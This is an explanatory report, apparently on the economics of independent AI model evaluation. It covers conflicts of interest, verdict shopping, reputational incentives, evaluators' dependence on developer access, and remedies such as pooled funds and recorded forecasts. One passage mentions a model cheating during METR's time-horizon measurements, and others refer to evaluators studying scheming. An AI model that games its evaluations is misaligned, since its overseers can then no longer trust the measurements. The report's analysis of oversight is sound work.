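Accepting confidentiality can therefore give an evaluator better evidence, and the release example gives a rough idea of when the trade is worthwhile. The shallow review described earlier is worth 1.05 and the deep one 3.05. Suppose the evaluator can publish the shallow review in full, so that customers can check it and will certainly act on it, but can publish only the verdict from the deep one. If customers ignore a verdict they can't check, the deep review is worth nothing to them. The deep review becomes the better choice once the chance that customers will believe the verdict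 and act on it exceeds about 34%.

This calculation assumes the evaluator's verdict is honest. A reader deciding whether to believe a bare verdict would want to know who chose the evaluator and who pays for its work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing power and must approve each member of the team. METR relies on donations and accepts no fee for its evaluations, but developers have given it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research.

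## How do payment and selection affect an evaluator's verdict?

An evaluator hired by the developer it judges may lose its next contract if its report is harsh. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that even an unpaid evaluator may fear losing future business after an unfavourable report. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) list other ties: an evaluator may depend on regular contracts from one company, its staff may hope to work there, and staff who came from AI companies may still hold shares that they can't yet sell. Their cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing Enron's accounts.

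Selection can distort the verdict even if every evaluator is honest and no money changes hands. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being hazardous, just above the 9.1% cut-off for release in the release example. Five evaluators use different methods, and their estimates scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An evaluator picked at random would give an estimate below the cut-off about 38% of the time. If the developer can tell from past work which of the five will give the lowest estimate, and chooses that one, it gets a figure below the cut-off about 91% of the time. The public then reads one honest report and cannot tell that the other four evaluators would have given higher estimates.

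### The certifier that reveals very little

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri asked what a profit-seeking certifier would choose to reveal. In his model, a seller knows the quality of its product but buyers don't. The certifier can learn the quality and never lies. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and the seller then decides whether to pay. Buyers understand the rule and pay whatever they expect the product to be worth.

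Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 1 to buyers, with all values equally likely. If the certifier discloses the exact quality, it earns the most by charging a fee of 0.25. Sellers whose products are worth less than 0.5 don't get certified, so buyers pay 0.25 for an uncertified product, the average value of those products. Half of all sellers pay the fee, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 across all sellers.

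The certifier can earn four times as much by disclosing only that the seller paid as it can by disclosing exact quality. If buyers assume that anyone without a certificate has the worst possible product, every seller needs one. The average certified product is then worth 0.5, so the certifier can charge up to 0.5, and buyers learn nothing. Exact disclosure earns less because it drives away sellers of poor products, and the certifier loses their fees.

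When some products would do buyers more harm than good, the certifier discloses a little more. It certifies any product that meets a minimum standard, set at the point where buyers are just willing to have the product. This rule is useful to buyers, but not to anyone else the product might hurt. If customers bear only 20 of the 100 in harm in the release example, they will accept any model whose chance of hazard is below one third. A certifier that sells certificates to developers would pass every model up to that level, while the public would want it to stop at one eleventh.

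Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full disclosure, because the seller of a good product will pay a rival certifier to distinguish that product from the average. AI evaluators may compete too little to produce full disclosure, since they tend to specialise in different risks. But most of them are nonprofits, and METR publishes far more than a pass-or-fail result. Lizzeri's model therefore better describes a commercial market in certificates, which the new state schemes for verification organisations could create.

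### Shopping for a good verdict

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro are less hopeful about competition in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), which is about agencies that rate the risk of bonds and similar investments. The company issuing the investment sees each agency's proposed rating and pays only for a rating it uses. An agency that offers a poor rating therefore earns nothing, which gives it a reason to inflate its ratings. The main deterrent is the business it would lose later if the investment failed and investors blamed the rating.

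The issuer can also approach several agencies and publish only the best rating. Sophisticated investors allow for this, but trusting ones take ratings at face value. Bolton and his co-authors show that investors can therefore be worse off with two agencies than with one. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and a failure is less likely to expose the agency. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, when one agency refused a bank a top rating, the bank would try another.

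A developer can shop for a pass even if no evaluator inflates its results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being hazardous, and each evaluator uses the test from the release example, which flags 80% of hazardous models and 10% of safe ones. The developer consults several evaluators whose errors are independent, and shows customers a pass if it gets one. The customers know nothing about the other evaluators and use any model with a pass.

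| Evaluators consulted | Hazardous models with at least one pass | Safe models with at least one pass | Customers' payoff if they see only a pass | Customers' payoff if they see every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 0.72 | 5.68 |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | −1.77 | 5.70 |

Adding a second evaluator makes customers much better off if they see both results, but much worse off if the developer can hide one. If the developer can choose which results to show from three evaluators, customers who trust what they see would do better to avoid every model. Shopping for a favorable verdict does less harm when hazards are rare. When the chance of a hazard is 5%, customers do about as well with two evaluators as with one, because the second also clears safe models that the first flagged by mistake.

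Bolton and his co-authors recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating and that all ratings become public. Paying in advance stops the agency from losing its fee over a bad rating, but without mandatory publication the issuer could still commission three ratings and publish only one. Parts of the AI market allow similar selective disclosure. The US government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, chose the data company Scale AI as its first independent model evaluator. When Scale announced the agreement, it advertised that developers could take its tests and choose whether to share the results with the institute. This option probably attracts developers who would otherwise avoid testing, but it also lets them withhold bad results.

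### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone changes who hires and pays the examiner comes from factories in western India. In the state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. The audit reports went to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the old system, chosen at random, and moved the other 233 to a new one with four changes:

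- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurement.
- A separate technical team revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the second team.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system cut such readings by about 80%.

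Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the rest. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the false readings, rather than the auditors' character.

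The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got the first three together. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough by themselves. Pay for accuracy started later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by the second year the auditors had also learned that the repeat measurements were really being done.

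#### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest of the four changes to copy, because a fund can pay an AI evaluator as easily as it pays a pollution auditor. Random assignment is harder. Gujarat's auditors measured the same pollutants with similar equipment, so one could replace another. A team that specialises in virology can't replace one that studies scheming, so random assignment may be limited to a lottery between two or three qualified organisations.

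A second team can repeat a test of an AI model if the developer keeps the version that the first team examined and gives the second team the same access. Repeating the test would catch invented or careless results. But two honest teams could still disagree widely. METR's own estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on how it counted the model's cheating. Disagreement between evaluators would therefore be much weaker evidence of misconduct than disagreement between two measurements of the same chimney.

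Pay for accuracy is the hardest to transfer, because nobody knows a model's true chance of causing a catastrophe. A fund could plant known faults in a test model and pay evaluators for each one they found, with deductions for false alarms. But evaluators who are good at finding planted faults may not be as good at finding real ones. Paying for each problem reported would be worse, because it would reward false alarms. Kalkar and colleagues reject both that and any bonus for a favourable result.

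The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish the plants. If the same reforms made AI evaluators' reports more truthful but developers could still ignore them, release decisions might not change.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR doesn't charge for its assessments, but it accepts model access and free usage from developers. It relies on donations, which have grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The free usage has some value to METR and a developer could withdraw it, so refusing fees doesn't make METR entirely independent of the companies it examines.

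Donations can also create conflicts of interest. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, citing its links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. That rules out the most direct conflict, but a donor's wealth could still depend on an AI company's share price. To judge that risk, readers need to know who the large donors are and what they own.

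A developer can still have some influence over the text of an evaluation it didn't pay for. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR examined Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version.

Other evaluators are businesses, such as Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors presumably expect it to find paying customers.

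#### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest paid arrangement is Anthropic's with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic pays for Accenture's part directly. It said that urgency justified this and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture can also evaluate other developers, and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

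Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture had agreed to a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported.

These partnerships are probably a bigger problem than the evaluation fee. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe for business use could cost it far more than one evaluation contract. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron similarly gave it a reason to go easy on the audit. Accenture's size helps somewhat, since it doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive, and Faculty's evaluators may have little to do with the consultants who sell Claude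 projects. Outsiders can't tell how well Accenture separates the two groups, because the announcement didn't cover it.

#### The evaluators' conditions

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". AFP reported that the letter set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Accenture's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI seem to break the second condition.

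The letter came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. The Forum had already published minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations in 2025. Dave and colleagues describe these conditions as covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal (standing aside because of a conflict of interest). For embedded work, Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions in recommending that evaluators also keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts.

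The letter's conditions are looser than they may appear, because they let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. A flat fee doesn't formally depend on the findings, but a renewal may, and an evaluator that hopes for a renewal knows this. The Forum's members also have interests of their own. People from the nonprofits Transluce and AVERI spoke at its launch, and a rule against other commercial business would exclude large consultancies that might compete with such groups for places inside AI companies. The rule is still sensible, because an evaluator that sells a developer other services has more reason to go easy on it, as Arthur Andersen had when it was both auditor and consultant to Enron.

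### What paid evaluators can offer

Donations might not pay for enough evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and those who worked on the Hugging Face investigation had to rely on AI agents. A firm like Accenture can assign far more people at short notice. If rules such as Illinois's yearly audit spread, someone will have to examine every large developer on a fixed schedule, and foundations may not want to fund routine work. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER AI Act partly because it would create a market, drawing engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into a field whose experts mostly work for the developers.

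Medical research offers a rough comparison. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve a study on people before it can start. Universities run some of these boards with academics who fit the work around their other duties, while commercial boards review studies as a business. Coons, in *Research Professionals Question Structure, Effectiveness of IRBs*, cites a 2016 report that commercial boards handled more than 70% of reviews. Their members are quick and practised, and some meet at least weekly.

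Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist quoted in the same article, worries that a board that answers to investors may choose the fastest legal option even when a study could be made more ethical, though she doesn't accuse these boards of breaking the rules. She also points out that nobody has a good direct measure of a board's quality, so critics have to argue from its structure. AI evaluation has the same problem. Without repeat measurements like Gujarat's, it is hard to show whether a paid evaluator's reports are worse than an unpaid one's or just as good.

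Speed also matters. In the release example, each week of delay lost 0.5, so a paid evaluator that finished four weeks sooner than a charity with a waiting list would save 2, about two thirds of the value of the whole review. But if the paid evaluator passed more hazardous models to please its customer, and caught only 40% of them instead of 80%, the value of the review would fall by 2, cancelling the saving.

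### Ways to separate money from verdicts

#### A common fund

Developers could finance a shared fund that chooses and pays evaluators on their behalf. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each large company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company on the figures they used in 2025. They propose that the Frontier Model Forum set up the fund and that an independent nonprofit run it.

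Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make the payments compulsory. Their proposal is based partly on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors and collects fees from publicly traded companies. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator of the AI fund. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for investigating incidents and for repeating evaluations, much like Gujarat's re-checks. Neither the developers nor the first evaluator could block these investigations or repeat evaluations.

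A compulsory pooled fund looks much stronger than a voluntary one, because a company that contributes voluntarily can threaten to leave if it dislikes the results. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. Pooling also leaves evaluators dependent on the industry, even though they no longer depend on a single developer. Developers may all prefer lenient evaluators, so evaluators paid from a fund that developers controlled together could be as lenient as those paid by one developer.

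A fund would also need to be large. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, at least four times what Koivula and Tlaie would ask of any one company.

#### Assignment by a third party

Someone other than the developer can choose the evaluator even when the developer pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, can order a firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. When the authority chooses, the firm can't shop around. In the example with five evaluators, choosing one at random would reduce the chance of an estimate below the cut-off from 91% to 38%. Random choice would remove the bias from selection, but a single estimate would still often be wrong.

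Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the work. A committee would compare prices only among bidders with adequate methods, staff and security. If several qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but it couldn't name a replacement.

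This needs a reasonable number of evaluators and a committee that can tell good ones from bad, and neither exists yet for most AI risks. Concerns about secrecy could further reduce the number of available evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion in October 2026 would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, a small organisation could depend on a single developer for most of its work, which is one of the dangers Koivula and Tlaie describe.

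#### Charity and the state

Charitable funding lets an evaluator refuse the developer's money without waiting for a new law. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals in 2025 for research to improve tests of AI capabilities, with grants typically between $200,000 and $5 million. But Koivula and Tlaie consider charitable money too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors also choose which organisations to fund, so they influence verdicts much as a developer does by choosing its evaluator, though possibly in the opposite direction.

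Government bodies such as UK AISI don't need to win a developer's next contract, but they depend on ministers and legislators, who may want their country's AI companies to succeed. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the body that oversees evaluators from political change, budget restrictions and government pay limits. Pay is probably the most immediate problem, since AI companies are trying to hire the same people. Taxpayers would also pay to examine a product that somebody else profits from, so Kalkar and colleagues would charge the developers.

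#### Independence rules

The Illinois law requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor that is financially independent of it, so the developer still hires its own auditor. A rule like this can exclude an auditor that owns the developer's shares or sells it other services, as Arthur Andersen did, but it does little about an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year.

Charnock and colleagues consider several rules from other industries. Rotating evaluators between reviews limits familiarity and reduces the value of pleasing any one developer, but each new team has to learn the developer's systems. A waiting period before an evaluator's staff can join a developer they have examined makes a job there less tempting, but it also makes recruitment harder. Banning everyone with past ties to an AI company would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. They therefore expect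 disclosure and case-by-case management of conflicts to be particularly important. However, disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it and can encourage exaggeration.

#### Liability

Making evaluators pay for harm they negligently missed would give them a financial reason to be careful. But a nonprofit with tens of millions of dollars could cover only a small part of the $1 billion in damage that Anthropic's draft bill treats as catastrophic. Evaluators might also protect themselves by flagging nearly everything, which would make their flags uninformative. Charnock and colleagues instead favour protecting evaluators from lawsuits over work within the agreed scope, because fear of being sued by the developer can make them test less or soften their conclusions. A law could bar lawsuits over honest unfavourable findings while leaving evaluators liable for negligent reassurance.

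Liability changes what a developer wants from an evaluator. In the release example, a developer that bears only 20 of the 100 in harm ignores a flag, so it has no use for an accurate evaluator but some use for a lenient one that reassures customers. Once it bears more than 23.75, it will hold back a flagged model and has a reason to pay for a test that catches real hazards. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers with credible outside evaluations, and an insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to know the true risk. They acknowledge that this will be difficult because harm from AI could be global. If a disaster exceeded the developer's assets and insurance combined, other people would still bear part of the loss, and the developer would again have too little reason to want a strict evaluator.

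## How do reputation, dependence on access and shared beliefs affect an evaluator's verdict?

An evaluator that takes no fee still has something to lose from its verdict. People will blame it if it passes a model that later does harm. It looks alarmist if it flags a model that turns out to be safe, and the developer may be less willing to work with it again.

Suppose an evaluator loses 1 if a model it passed does harm, and 1 if people find out that a model it flagged was safe. Suppose also that people find out about only 2% of the safe models it flags, because a flagged model may never reach the public. If the chance of hazard is p, the evaluator's expected loss is p from a pass and 0.02(1 − p) from a flag. It therefore flags any model with p above 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, whereas the deciding body in the release example would release any model with p below 9.1%.

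If the evaluator also loses 0.2 in future access for each flag, it flags a model only when p is above 0.22/1.02, or about 21.6%. It is now far too lenient instead of far too cautious, even though its tests haven't changed.

More generally, let H be the evaluator's loss when a model it passed does harm, and F its loss when people learn that a flagged model was safe. Let s be the chance that they learn this, and c the cost of a flag in lost access. The evaluator flags a model when

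p > (sF + c)/(H + sF).

With H and F both equal to 1, the cut-off varies widely:

| Chance that people learn a flagged model was safe | Cost of a flag in lost access | Evaluator flags above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 0.073 | 9.1% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 21.6% |
| 10% | 0 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

Nobody has measured these four quantities for an AI evaluator, so outsiders can't say which way a particular evaluator is biased. Fear of blame and fear of losing access might cancel out, as they do when the penalty for a flag is 0.073.

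An evaluator's lean changes its verdict only when the evidence puts the chance of hazard between the evaluator's cut-off and the deciding body's. If the chance was 5% before the test in the release example, a bad result raises it to 29.6% and a good result lowers it to 1.2%, and both evaluators report either result correctly. If it was 2%, a bad result raises it only to 14%, so the evaluator that fears losing access passes a model that the deciding body would want to hold back. If it was 20%, a good result lowers it only to 5.3%, so the evaluator that fears only blame flags a model that the deciding body would want to release.

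### Advice that hides its own mistakes

The 2% in the example illustrates a general problem with advice against doing something. Camara and Dupuis study this problem in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (2019). In one of their examples, a referee recommends that a journal reject a paper. If the editor agrees, the paper stays obscure and nobody questions the recommendation.

In one model, an expert who wants to seem competent may recommend inaction against their own evidence if the audience already leans that way. Without later evidence, the audience can judge the expert only by whether the advice matched what it already believed.

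A reputation for accuracy can make it easier for an evaluator to hide a mistaken warning. Suppose people think a model has a 40% chance of being safe enough to use. If an evaluator whose tests are right 90% of the time warns against it, that chance falls to 7%, so probably nobody uses the model or learns whether the warning was right. If the tests are right only 65% of the time, the chance falls to 26%, and a few customers may still try the model. Camara and Dupuis show that for some starting beliefs an audience can trust the weaker expert's report but not the stronger one's.

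AI evaluators may get more feedback than this, because a developer can ignore a flag and release the model. But a year without incident after release doesn't prove that the flag was wrong, since a rare disaster may not have happened yet.

### Wanting to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, consider an expert who doesn't care what the deciding body does and only wants to look well informed. The audience hears the expert's report, later learns the truth, and revises its opinion of the expert. Honesty is generally not the best policy for such an expert.

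Suppose an evaluator's evidence ranges from −1 (strongly suggesting that a model is hazardous) to 1 (strongly suggesting that it is safe), and the truth, x, is −1 if the model is hazardous and 1 if it is safe. The evaluator's ability ranges from 0, where its evidence is pure noise, to 1, and the audience expects it to be ½. If the audience believes a report of m, its opinion of the evaluator changes in proportion to mx/(1 + mx/2). After a report of 0.8, that opinion rises by 0.57 units if the model is safe and falls by 1.33 units if it is hazardous.

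If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start and the evaluator's evidence is 0.8, the model is 70% likely to be safe. On average, the evaluator would gain nothing by honestly reporting 0.8 but would gain 0.08 by reporting 0.42, so it does better by understating its evidence.

An evaluator faces a different temptation when the starting belief is lopsided. Suppose everyone thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe, and the evaluator finds mild evidence of hazard, scored at −0.4. It still thinks safety is 86% likely. If the audience would believe its report, its best choice is to report 0.84, which is strong evidence of safety.

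An audience that understands these incentives will not take precise reports at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the expert can convey at most two messages, so it can indicate which way its evidence points but not how strong that evidence is. When the starting belief favors one side strongly enough, the expert can't convey anything.

This is a serious problem if hazards are rare. In the release example, a flagged model still has a 70% chance of being safe. An evaluator whose audience only counts right and wrong calls would pass that model and would usually be right, but the deciding body needs to know about the flag.

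Experts may also leave out useful detail. Advice with conditions attached is more helpful, but *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) argues that giving such advice makes experts look more confident, so their reputations suffer more if it proves wrong. For example, an evaluator might think a model is safe only while the developer monitors its internal agents, but report simply that the model is safe.

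METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't match this account very well, because METR openly stated how uncertain its estimates were. One possible reason is that evaluators also want a reputation for honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a result by Olszewski in which an expert who cares only about seeming honest tells the truth if the audience has some separate information about what the expert saw. Repeating some of an evaluator's tests would supply that information.

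#### Following the first verdict

An evaluator that reports after another has an extra reason to hide what it found. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own information to protect their reputations. In their account, able managers tend to see the same things, so one who disagrees with a colleague looks less able. In a later comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, except in special cases, herding doesn't require able people to see the same things.

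Suppose two evaluators report in turn on whether a model can carry out a certain cyberattack. Everyone starts at 60% that it can, and each evaluator's tests give the right answer 70% of the time, with independent errors. The first evaluator reports that the model can do it, which raises the chance to 78%. The second evaluator's tests suggest that it can't, which brings the chance back to 60%. The model is still more likely than not to be capable of the attack, so an evaluator that wants its verdict to prove right repeats the first one. A deciding body that assumed both reports reflected the evaluators' own test results would put the chance at 89%, when the evidence supports only 60%.

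Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in a longer line of experts, the later ones eventually stop adding information before anyone has established the truth. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested such reputational incentives in the laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. People reported more truthfully when the truth was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but other behaviour didn't fit the theory.

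AI evaluators often study different questions, so they have had few chances to copy one another's verdicts. The developer's own verdict may influence them more. When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, it knows what Anthropic's staff, who know more about the model, concluded. A reviewer that disagrees risks looking less informed. METR disagreed anyway in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

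### Wanting to look unbiased

An evaluator can distort its advice even if it wants exactly what the deciding body wants. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an honest adviser cares about its reputation only because it wants the deciding body to listen next time. The deciding body suspects the adviser may be biased, and this suspicion is enough to make an honest adviser lie.

Suppose a deciding body thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist that reports a hazard whatever it finds. Half of all models are hazardous, and the evaluator's tests are right 80% of the time. If honest evaluators report what they find, a report of safety proves that the evaluator isn't an alarmist. A report of hazard lowers the deciding body's estimate of the chance that the evaluator is honest from 50% to 17% if the alarm turns out to be false, and to 44% even if the hazard turns out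 to be real.

An earlier alarm, even a correct one, makes the evaluator's next hazard report less credible. After that next report, the deciding body puts the chance of hazard at 80% if the earlier report was "safe", 59% if it was a correct alarm and 53% if it was a false alarm. An honest evaluator that expects a more important decision later therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a hazard now. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the earlier advice conveys no information.

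AI evaluators face suspicion from two sides. If people in government or at a developer think that evaluators exaggerate catastrophe, an honest evaluator gains credibility by playing a hazard down. If the public suspects it of going easy on friends at the developer, it gains credibility by being harsher than its evidence warrants. METR's critics have pointed to its links with people at Anthropic, so METR may feel some pressure to be too harsh when it writes about that company.

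In Morris's model, concern for reputation also makes a biased adviser behave better and helps the deciding body learn which advisers are honest. Either benefit can outweigh the lost candour, so concealing evaluators' past records just to relieve the pressure on honest ones would be a mistake.

### What losing access would cost

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model shows that an evaluator may have little power over the terms of its work. According to NPR, the two agreed on five business days for testing before release, although the AI Evaluator Forum's standard says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

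A well-established evaluator may have more to lose from a quarrel with a developer. METR's *Updates* lists seven publications on Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026, and METR could lose a whole series of such studies if it fell out with the company. NPR reported METR's disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free usage "incentivize a cordial relationship" with AI companies.

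METR has also described how this affected its *Frontier Risk Report*. Companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR says it still stands by its conclusions.

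Leaving out weak claims is mostly normal editing. The right to withdraw silently is more troubling, because a company that expected a bad result could have left without readers ever knowing. METR's disclosure makes the report easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how much milder the report became.

Some evidence suggests that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. Five months after METR's critical review in May, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any outside evaluator. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic had publicly committed itself to independent evaluation. A less prominent evaluator might not get the same treatment.

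An evaluator can also lose information while keeping its formal access, if the developer's staff become afraid to help. thezvi reports that three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside work on safety. thezvi thinks the dismissals could have a chilling effect on other staff, whether or not OpenAI was right to make them. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access in the week Balesni left.

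Hope of future gain can have the same effect as fear of losing access. Staff may want a job at the developer, and the evaluator itself may hope that the developer will buy it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wasn't working towards a sale, but an evaluator that would accept such an offer has a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

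### Friends, careers and a common outlook

Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. METR's recruitment page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", presumably because METR competes with them for staff. METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

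Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise and so have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Bloomfield has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. A field this young probably can't avoid such ties, but they make it unpleasant to write a harsh report, because it may criticize a friend or former colleague.

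Shared beliefs between evaluators and developers are harder to spot than friendships. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, and similar thinking about AI risk. They warn of an ideological "monoculture". An evaluator from the same circle as the developer's safety team may worry about the same disasters and overlook the same everyday harms.

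Many evaluators also exist to serve a cause. METR says its mission is to gather evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it believes that humanity could lose control of advanced AI. Apollo Research's stated goal is to reduce or prevent the development of AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks. People with such aims probably suffer more from passing a dangerous model than from flagging a safe one, which makes H larger than F in the formula and lowers the cut-off.

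A sincere belief can change the verdict even without any such preference. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a model has a 35% chance of being hazardous, while the deciding body starts at 5%. When the model passes the test in the release example, the evaluator's estimate falls to 10.7%, so it recommends holding the model back. The same result would have lowered the deciding body's estimate to 1.2%. If every evaluator in the field starts at 35%, their agreement will look like confirmation, though it comes mainly from what they believed before the test.

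METR says that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority when it assesses companies. Its record gives this some support, since it judged that neither o3 nor GPT-5.6 Sol posed the gravest risks it was looking for. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators have values, but ask them not to let those values decide the findings in advance. They recommend treating bias as foreseeable and managing it, as forensic science has had to do.

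### Remedies and the distortions they cure

**Guaranteed access** would address an evaluator's fear of losing access. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator would state in a written plan, before testing, what it needed to see and for how long. The public body that oversees evaluators would check that the request was proportionate. If the developer objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to conclude, so a developer would gain less by withholding information.

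The Illinois law doesn't go this far, because the developer still chooses its auditor and can replace it. A law also can't easily compel the informal help that makes an evaluator's work go well, such as an engineer's willingness to explain a confusing log.

Guaranteed access may also make an evaluator much too cautious if it still fears blame. In the opening example, removing the 0.2 penalty for a flag lowers the evaluator's cut-off from 21.6% to 2%, well below the deciding body's 9.1%. Avoiding this means reducing the evaluator's fear of blame as well as its fear of the developer.

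**Recusal and cooling-off periods** deal with personal interests. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Apollo also turns down grants and investments from companies it evaluates, though it accepts payment for the work. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict that it couldn't remove. According to NPR, METR's policy balances "required skills and potential bias", so a conflict doesn't always exclude someone.

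A cooling-off period covers staff who might join the developer, but recusal doesn't help when the whole organisation hopes to be bought. Banning the organisation from selling itself to a developer for some years after an evaluation would address this, though investors would dislike it. None of these rules does much about shared beliefs, because the colleague who replaces a recused evaluator probably has the same outlook.

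Recorded forecasts could correct the incentive to look right. The evaluator would state a probability of hazard before release, and someone would later score it by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a hazard as 1 and no hazard as 0. If the true chance is 5%, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0475. Forecasting 1% would raise it to 0.0491, and forecasting 20% would raise it to 0.07. A probability also lets the evaluator convey how strong its evidence is, instead of having to choose between "safe" and "hazardous".

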